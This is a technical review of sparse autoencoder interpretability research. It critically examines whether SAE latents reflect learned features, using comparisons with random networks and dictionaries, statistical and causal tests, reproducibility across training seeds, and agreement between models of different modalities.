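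In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) compared BiomedParse, a model trained on biomedical images, with an untrained copy. Using about 910,000 slices from CT and MRI scans, they trained autoencoders on each model with 96 different settings. They gave a latent a high monosemanticity score if the ten images that activate it most show the same organs and the latent is specific to few organs. For each setting, they averaged the scores of the ten best latents.

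The table shows the results for these and other networks. A range covers several settings or sets of tasks.

| Measure | Network | Trained | Random | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score | Pythia-6.9B | High | Similar | No |
| Token entropy | Pythia | Rises with depth | Lower, no rise | Yes |
| Explained variance | BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.587–0.915 | Partly |
| Monosemanticity by organ | BiomedParse | 0.036–0.394 | 0.038–0.202 | Partly |
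| Classifying anatomy (AUC) | BiomedParse | about 0.82 at best | 0.606–0.651 | Yes |
| Swiss-Prot concepts matched | ESM-2 | 143 | 0 | Yes |
| Coverage of squares | Chess | 0.48 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Coverage of squares | Othello | 0.52 | 0.27 | Partly |
| Board reconstruction | Chess | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Board reconstruction | Othello | 0.95 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Latents named for movements | OpenVLA | 15–31 | 0 | Yes |

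In Wesp and colleagues' study, an untrained copy of BiomedParse at its best autoencoder settings scored higher on monosemanticity than the trained model did at its worst. The choice of settings can therefore matter as much to this score as whether the network was trained. They write that the untrained model's monosemanticity falls well below that of both trained models, but this is true in general only of the other trained model, DINOv3, which scored between 0.356 and 0.714.

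A latent that always fired, and so carried no information, could reach the coverage of 0.27 for Othello in Karvonen and colleagues' random network. On average, about half the squares are occupied in a random game, so each colour holds about a quarter of the board. For a typical statement about a square, such a latent would have a precision of about 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.4. If the evaluation code capped coverage at two thirds of its proper value, as Cao and colleagues' analysis implies, this F1 would appear as a coverage of 0.27. Board reconstruction excludes such latents because it counts only those with a precision of at least 0.95.

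The measures that separate trained from random networks mostly depend on labels that a single token or patch doesn't reveal. A random network keeps the information that a residue is glycine, but identifying the residue as part of a binding site requires combining information from many residues in a particular way. The position of a chess piece likewise depends on the whole list of moves. Heap and colleagues suggest that text and board games also give different results because the naturally sparse properties of language, such as the occurrence of a rare word, carry meaning, while a useful chess concept like a fork need not be rare.

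A clear difference between a trained network and a random one shows that training put the information into the network, but not that the autoencoder contributed anything. For chess networks, linear probes on raw activations would probably show the same gap.

### The geometry of the dictionary

Training also affects a dictionary in ways that require no labels or descriptions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, studied how evenly a dictionary spreads its directions. If $\Phi$ is the matrix whose $F$ columns are the directions $\phi_i$, in $d$ dimensions, the leverage of latent $i$ is

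$$h_i = \phi_i^\top (\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\phi_i.$$

It is low if the other directions can easily stand in for this one. The leverages always add up to $d$, and the ratio

$$R = \frac{d}{F(F-d)}\left(\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i} - F\right)$$

equals 1 when they are all the same and is higher when they are uneven. For the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the leverages are 0.82, 0.68 and 0.50, so $R$ is 1.13. Three evenly spaced directions would give exactly 1.

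Large random dictionaries had ratios of at most 1.0005, while 40 published decoder matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders, had ratios between 1.0055 and 1.2018. Borobia and colleagues then used the same recipe to train autoencoders on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy. The copy's dictionaries had ratios of 1.0038 to 1.0065, and the ratio separated the trained model's dictionaries from the copy's in all ten pairs of layers.

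The unevenness therefore comes mostly from what the network learned, not from fitting an autoencoder. This is evidence that dictionaries for trained networks aren't interchangeable with dictionaries for random ones. However, the ratio describes a whole dictionary, so it can't show which latents correspond to concepts.

### Random dictionaries for Gemma and Llama

The other control keeps the trained network but fixes parts of the autoencoder at random values. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma, with 160 latents active on average. "Nearly frozen" decoder directions keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

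| Dictionary | Explained variance | Classification with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Decoder frozen, directions matched to the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The nearly frozen dictionary scored 0.87 on automated interpretability (0.88 in one passage of the paper), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one and 0.5 for chance. Only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random dictionaries match trained ones and that the usual measures can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

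Saying that frozen or nearly frozen dictionaries "match" fully trained ones overstates several of these results. In classification, where guessing scores 0.5, the best frozen dictionary keeps 87% of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing, and the nearly frozen one keeps 72%. Across all models, layers and types of autoencoder, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a difference that wasn't significant could still be real.

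In the editing test, a language model processes a statement about Paris, and the researchers replace some of the latents' values with those for Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but doesn't change other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

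By that standard, a fully frozen decoder hardly edits facts, scoring 0.55 or 0.56, while the trained dictionary clearly does edit them. On a later Gemma layer and on Llama, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. One random dictionary for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Because the trained dictionaries could barely edit facts on those layers, their close agreement with the random ones is not evidence that random directions can edit facts.

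### How much can a nearly frozen latent learn?

The strongest results for random dictionaries come from the nearly frozen decoder, and an obvious objection is that a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. If $r$ is the random starting direction, a latent at the limit can point in the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a given feature. By choosing $u$ well, training can raise this to about 0.6 for any feature.

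Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. That rules out a close match with an arbitrary feature, but not the partial match of 0.6. They also tried stricter limits. The table's second column shows the largest coefficient $u$ can have, and the last row repeats the fully frozen decoder.

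| Minimum cosine similarity | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Even a learned part of 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69, more than half the way to the fully trained dictionary's value. It also more than doubles the editing score's margin over an edit that does nothing. On these two measures, then, the objection is right that small learned changes account for much of the improvement and that a nearly frozen dictionary isn't random.

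Letting the decoder learn doesn't improve classification, because classification uses only the latents' activations. These depend on the encoder, which could learn in every row of this table. Automated interpretability also uses only the activations, so a score of 0.87 with nearly random decoder directions shows that the score hardly depends on those directions, not that latents which fire at random look interpretable.

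Freezing the encoder is a better test of that, and most latents then failed to reach 0.7. Some still did, which is notable because their encoder directions were entirely random and training could adjust only the point at which each latent activated. Some random directions in a trained network evidently respond to describable properties. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure interpretability under the stricter limits on the decoder.

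These results weaken two common arguments for a dictionary, that its latents have good descriptions and that one of them predicts a given label. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often predict a label reasonably well by chance.

### Random directions in vision models

There is less evidence from random directions for image models, and it is mixed. Olson and colleagues compared latents from all 40 layers of DINOv2 with an equal number of random vectors on WordNet coverage, which is the share of a WordNet branch's classes that activate a latent.

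| Directions | Total | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

Latents did about 80 times as well as random vectors, but only one latent in a thousand passed the higher threshold. A latent that fires on a single class automatically gets a coverage of 1, and Olson and colleagues don't state how many of the 479 latents do this. If many do, the advantage over random vectors could partly reflect how selective the latents are rather than how well they match broader categories.

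Korznikov and colleagues compared public dictionaries for four CLIP layers with untrained ones of the same design. They selected latents active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs and displayed images at several levels of activation. Some trained latents in two of the layers had clearer themes, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and they call the difference "not always sharp". They present only pictures, with no score to measure how large the difference is.

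A fair random dictionary also has to be as sparse as the trained one, which is hard to arrange. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), the random encoder had 131,072 latents, like the trained one, and nearly the same average number active per input (123 and 128). But the median input activated only 50 random latents, and 11% of the random latents never fired in the sample. This happened because all latents shared a single threshold, which suits some directions much better than others. A random dictionary might therefore do badly because of its threshold rather than its directions.

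### Statistical tests for individual latents

Controls like these evaluate whole dictionaries. For individual latents, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes a statistical test based on knockoffs, which are artificial copies of variables. Each latent gets a copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then receives the latents and their copies together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of the copy, the test statistic is

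$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

For a latent with no information about the label, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. The test selects every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le 0.1.$$

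Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in a Pythia-70M dictionary, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The test selected 129 of them. At most 11 latents can have had an equally large negative value, because 12 would make the ratio 13/129, just over the limit.

This is a sensible way to avoid false matches when testing hundreds of latents. But Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% represent noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. A latent for Arabic script should fail a test about film reviews, however real it is. A latent that duplicates another can fail too, because the test measures what each one adds to the rest. The guarantee also depends on a Gaussian approximation of the latents' distribution, which fits poorly if a latent is zero on most inputs. Latents from a random dictionary could also pass the test, since random directions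 in a trained network can carry information about sentiment.

Passing such a test also doesn't show that changing the latent would change the network's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that correlations, rank tests and similar statistics generally can't determine whether it would. Suppose every natural input produces an activation of the form $(x_1, 0)$. A network that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_1 + 5x_2$ then give the same output on every natural input, so any statistic computed from those inputs is the same for both. But adding the direction $(0, 1)$ to the activation leaves the first network's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5.

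In a real network, researchers can calculate the missing information from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. If an intervention changes the activation $h$ by $\Delta(h)$ and the output is $F(h)$, its approximate average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big].$$

Guo and colleagues deleted single latents in four pairs of language models and dictionaries. The gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where the deletion had any effect. A linear probe was right in only 17–35% of them, which is worse than guessing. This is probably in part because the probe used only the last token and predicted no change for latents active elsewhere.

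In an example picked after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Deleting the latent that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. In a more extreme case, from the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$, a latent that predicted movement in one direction pushed the arm the other way.

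The gradient can also be large for a random direction, so researchers still need a comparison with random deletions of equal size before they can conclude that the network uses a latent as a separate unit.

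## Do two training runs find the same features?

A less drastic test than randomising a network or a dictionary is to train the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and check whether the latents of one run have counterparts in the other.

### Matching latents

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers have to pair them up, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They can pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose one run produced latents A1 and A2 and another produced B1 and B2, with these similarities:

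| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, so with a threshold of 0.7 both count as shared. A one-to-one pairing can match B1 with only one of them. The best total is 1.2, from pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, so only A1 counts as shared.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found nearly the same share of matches on real dictionaries whether they used the matching algorithm or simply took each latent's nearest neighbour, because the algorithm pairs most latents with their nearest neighbour anyway.

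The threshold matters more. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, and only about half of each one's squared length lies along the other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) varied the threshold in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Raising it lowered the share of recurring latents for every type of autoencoder they compared, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

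### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match the same latent in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two runs on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew or as more latents were active at a time, and rose with longer training.

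Some earlier results suggested more consistency between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier GPT-2 dictionaries that shared over 90% of their latents. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. In Paulo and Belrose's own comparison on GPT-2, dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty also agreed more across seeds than TopK ones.

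Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, found the opposite. On Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent SAE types, and matched TopK latents had an average similarity of 0.80. They chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type, so 0.80 is close to a best case. Their L1 dictionaries had many latents that fired rarely or never. These matched poorly and lowered the average, which may explain part of the conflict over L1.

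Gerasimov and colleagues have the most detailed data. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. A latent is stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The average latent recurred in about 75% of runs. The table also includes some of the other dictionary types they trained on the same layer.

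| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

With 64 active latents, 38% of TopK latents fall between the two groups, so a single comparison of two runs often can't show whether a latent is reproducible.

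The most repeatable setting may not be the most accurate. Raising $k$, the number of latents active per input, made TopK dictionaries less stable. But a higher $k$ also restored the missing general latents in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that many public dictionaries have too few active latents.

The lowest rates come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which counts a match only if two latents are each other's nearest neighbours. At the usual threshold of 0.7, only 2.7% of latents matched for Gemma 3 and 2.3% for a Llama model. The paper's explanation is that dictionaries eight times as wide as the activations allow many equivalent decompositions. But Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries were 21 times as wide as the activations and agreed far more between runs.

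The amount of training data could produce a gap of that size. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, but only 2% of the latents matched under a strict rule like Paulo and Belrose's. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore stop long before the latents have settled.

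More training doesn't make every latent stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Different directions in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can share no latents and still cover the same part of activation space. For example, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane can reconstruct any point in it with at most two active. Another run could learn the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees and reconstruct the plane equally well, but each latent's nearest counterpart would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none would match.

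Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared in about a quarter.

The pattern was similar in GPT-2, where unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than stable ones. The effective rank was 59–65% of the number of coordinates for unstable latents and 80–81% for stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also described another run's unstable latents almost as well as they described the first run's.

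This is good evidence of shared structure, but weaker than in the synthetic case. Even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that covers 60% of the dimensions. The difference in rank may also come partly from having far fewer unstable latents, since fewer directions usually spread less evenly. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

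Unstable latents also have less effect on GPT-2's predictions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by deleting four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Deleting the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings more often for unstable latents than for stable ones (38.9% against 11.3%), and phrases less often (4.1% against 32.0%).

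### Why the most important latents can fail to recur

In some models, the link between stability and importance does not hold for the most important latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened a language model's predictions. An average of 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

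The cause is a single dominant direction. A few very large activation values, the persistent outliers that also cause many dead latents, put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. Suppose this component has direction $v$ and strength $t$, and let $u$ be any direction at right angles to it. One latent pointing along $v$ can reconstruct the component, but so can a pair:

$$t\,v = \frac{t}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{t}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

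A single latent with direction $v$ can be replaced by a pair with directions $(v+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt{2}$, where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $v$. When the two are equally active, the parts along $u$ cancel. There are infinitely many choices of $u$, and the resulting pairs all work equally well. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so as long as there is room for both, nothing in the loss favours the single latent or any particular pair. If a second run uses a direction $u'$ at right angles to both $v$ and $u$, then $(v+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v+u')/\sqrt{2}$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and don't match.

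The example also shows why such latents seem important. Deleting one of the pair removes half of the dominant component and leaves the other latent's large part along $u$ with nothing to cancel it. Delisle and Tan measured these two effects separately in four models. Deleting only the parts of the top latents that lie outside the dominant component did 88–100% as much damage as deleting the whole latents. Much of the latents' apparent importance therefore comes from disrupting a cancellation that the autoencoder created.

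An L1 penalty should help, because the pair's values sum to $1.41t$ and the single latent's to $t$. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The network and the data were the same, so the training objective caused the disagreement.

They also removed the dominant component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 latents from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Excluding latents partly aligned with the component from the ranking of an existing dictionary had a similar effect. But sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dominant component explains why runs didn't share their top latents, but not why they disagreed in general.

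How often the top latents recur also depends on how one measures importance. Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's value, wherever it fired, with another of its own nonzero values instead of setting it to zero. With this measure, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred even with the dominant component left in, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

The same component can make reconstruction look better than it is. Dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant component unexplained. On DINOv2, where the first component held 96% of the variance, dictionaries explained 98.7% of the total but left 34% of the variance outside that component unexplained.

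### Instability in vision models and a disputed remedy

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reported similar disagreement in vision models. Over four runs on DINOv2, the average similarity of matched latents was 0.54 for TopK and 0.71 for ReLU with L1. The paper interprets a score of about 0.5 as meaning that half the concepts recur and half are new. That may be right, since Paulo and Belrose found separate groups of well-matched and poorly matched latents in language models. But the TopK average would also be 0.54 if every latent had a counterpart with that similarity.

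To fix this, they group the activations into 32,000 clusters with k-means and require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction. This raised the score to 0.93, with almost the same explained variance as TopK.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the improvement to initialization. Every run starts its decoder directions at the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries agree perfectly before training. They then initialized an ordinary TopK dictionary the same way. The table shows the results on DINOv2 patches, where distance is 1 minus the average similarity of matched latents.

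| Dictionary | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The ordinary dictionary stayed closer to its shared start than the restricted one did. On Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal dictionaries different starting directions. The nearest-neighbour distance between them fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 during training, compared with a fall to about 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The restriction therefore seems to slow agreement rather than produce it.

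These experiments used images from a single class, rabbits, and one layer of one language model, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The archetypal restriction could have other advantages. When Fel and colleagues tested dictionaries on collages of known objects, archetypal latents identified the objects with about 94% accuracy, compared with about 81% for TopK latents.

### When are two latents the same?

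Two latents can add the same direction to the reconstruction but respond to different inputs. For example, one might fire only on English text and the other only on French. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. They therefore distinguish similarity in direction, in activation and in effect on the network's output.

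*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested matched latents in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li deleted a latent from one run and, separately, its match from another run, then compared how the model's output changed. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

| Network | Latents | Pairs that pass |
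|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pair passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained latents. A pass is therefore good evidence that two latents do the same job. However, the dictionaries differed in sparsity, with 552 latents active at layer 6 of DINOv2 and 76 at layer 11, so the table doesn't separate the effect of layer from that of sparsity.

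Similar directions were not enough to pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 failed. Li's formula for the mismatch at the edited layer shows why:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the activations and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two latents fire on exactly the same patches. Reducing the error to 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Passing the usual threshold of 0.7 therefore shows that two latents are related, but not that they are interchangeable.

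One-to-one matching also handles splitting badly. If one run has a latent for dogs and another has four latents for kinds of dog, at most one of the four can be matched to the dog latent. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which divides each latent's activity among several counterparts in the way that minimises total mismatch. In an idealised case where the four latents each cover a quarter of the dog latent's squared activity, each gets a quarter of the match. In a full dictionary, each match also depends on all the other latents, so the shares are harder to interpret.

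But splitting doesn't explain most of the failures in Li's study. He also tried to reproduce each deletion with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary. This worked for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs in each setting. The dictionaries could still share a subspace, because reweighting rotated latents generally can't reproduce the original latent on every input.

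### Making dictionaries more repeatable

Besides longer training and an L1 penalty, researchers have proposed constraining each latent's encoder and decoder directions. Ordinary training doesn't require the two to be similar, and in many latents they are nearly perpendicular. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung fix their inner product at 1 for every latent. On Gemma 2 2B, this made separate runs agree more throughout training and almost eliminated dead latents.

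Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of dictionaries from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This is a sensible way to keep the reproducible latents, but it requires several training runs, and some of the latents became less stable during the further training.

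Claims of improved stability should be based on runs with different starting directions, and preferably on more than one measure of matching. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three: the average similarity to the nearest latent, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.7, and the share whose encoder and decoder both match. The average alone might improve just because many poor matches became slightly better.

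### Artifact, rotated directions or a longer list?

The latents that reconstruct the dominant component are the clearest case of an artifact. The large activations are real, but which latents TopK uses to reconstruct them depends on the seed. A slight change to the objective makes these latents match across seeds.

That verdict should not extend to every latent that fails to recur, because many of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, although its closest counterpart had a similarity of only 0.10. Such latents could be real features from a set too large for any one dictionary.

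Low agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are wrong, as two of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests show. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, matched latents in different runs had an average similarity of 0.60, partly because each run had to leave out most features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the dictionaries recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was still only 0.77 because several latents were good candidates for the same feature.

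If the list were the whole explanation, each further run should contain fewer new latents. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents present in only one run fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine. The share seemed to level off above zero, which would mean some latents never recur, but nine runs are too few to be sure. Common features should also recur more reliably than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

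Roughly 10% of GPT-2 latents almost never recur across training runs. Because a shared subspace does recur, these latents are probably better explained as rotated directions within it than as different selections from a long list of features. Both explanations can be true, since a small dictionary may leave out rare features and also divide a shared plane arbitrarily.

Latents that recur across training runs can still be wrong, since an objective that favours absorption may produce the same absorbing latent every time. But recurrence depends on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable, although automated descriptions could still score highly. Recurrence is therefore a useful check on descriptions, though a latent may fail to recur for several reasons.

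### Protein, tabular and game-playing models

Most research on seeds has used language and vision models, so it is unclear how far these rates apply to other kinds of model. Kendiukhov's two sets of Geneformer dictionaries matched the targets of entirely different transcription factors, but the sets also had different training data, so the seed may not be the cause.

The dominant-component problem could easily occur in genome models. In Evo 1, a few components account for nearly all the variance, and a TopK dictionary could split them among its latents in many equivalent ways.

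How much a change of seed matters depends on the claim. Simon and Zou's count of matched protein concepts could stay about the same even if different latents matched the concepts, and they could test this by repeating the count in a second training run. A claim about a single latent is more sensitive to the seed. Before anyone relies on Evo 2's prophage latent, or on the OpenVLA latent linked to failed runs, they should check that a second dictionary contains a latent that fires on the same inputs and has the same effect.

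## Do models of different modalities share features?

To match a "dog" latent in a vision model with one in a language model, researchers compare what activates each. They can't compare the latents' directions, as they do for two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds, because the vision and language models have separate coordinates. Comparing activations requires inputs with the same content for both models, usually photographs and their captions.

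### Matching through captions

The vision model processes the photographs and the language model processes their captions. If an image latent and a text latent activate strongly on the same photograph-caption pairs, they may represent the same concept. The correlation doesn't prove this, because an image latent for dogs could also correlate with a text latent for leashes.

Another method compares which items each model places close together. For example, given 1,000 captioned photographs, one of which shows a dog, it finds the ten photographs that one model places closest to the dog photograph and the ten captions that the other model places closest to the dog's caption. If four of the ten photographs match four of the ten captions, the overlap is 0.4, compared with about 0.01 by chance. A high overlap means that the two models group things similarly, but it can occur even if neither model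 has a single latent for dogs.

### Models trained separately

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the output of each of 24 models: text-embedding models, image models, language models, and models trained on images and text together. They measured how much each input's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between models, before and after encoding. The latents usually agreed better than the original vectors, most clearly between models of different modalities. Encoding also removed most of the disadvantage of ViT-MAE, a family of image models whose original vectors agreed unusually poorly with those of the other models.

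However, using latents reduced the overlap for some pairs of models with the same modality, and sometimes for the image encoders of models trained on both modalities. With 100 neighbours instead of ten, using latents consistently reduced the overlap. Bangachev and colleagues think this is because models share only their local structure. Part of the reason may be simpler. Two inputs with no shared active latents have a similarity of exactly zero, so sparse codes can't rank distant neighbours.

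Some of the improvement may also come from centring. The autoencoders subtract an offset that starts at the average vector, but the main comparison used uncentred original vectors. Subtracting the average increased agreement for every pair of models, even without an autoencoder. Comparing the latents with centred vectors would show how much of the improvement comes from sparsity.

The second experiment tested whether the latents of two models could be independent. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ contain the latent values of the two models, with one row per pair, the best total match is

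$$\mathrm{corr}(Z_1, Z_2) = \max_{\Pi} \frac{\langle Z_1, Z_2\Pi\rangle}{\|Z_1\|\,\|Z_2\|},$$

where $\Pi$ reorders the latents of the second model. The best of so many orderings will always show some agreement, so Bangachev and colleagues repeated the calculation after shuffling which inputs belonged together. The true pairs scored thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled average.

Shuffling leaves each dictionary's sparsity unchanged, so the objective alone can't explain the difference. But the agreement could still be weak, since with so many latents and pairs the test would detect even a weak correlation.

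Bangachev and colleagues explain the agreement with a simple model of each network's output:

$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X) \odot M) + \eta.$$

Here $Z(X)$ lists which attributes the input has and is the same for every network. The directions $A$, the strengths $M$ and the noise $\eta$ differ between networks. According to this model, the networks share only a property of the input. Two language models given the same text could share this without having learned anything, since even an untrained network preserves which words are present. Photographs and captions provide stronger evidence of learning, because a picture of a dog looks nothing like the word "dog", so both networks probably had to learn to recognise the attribute. Repeating the test on untrained networks would help check this.

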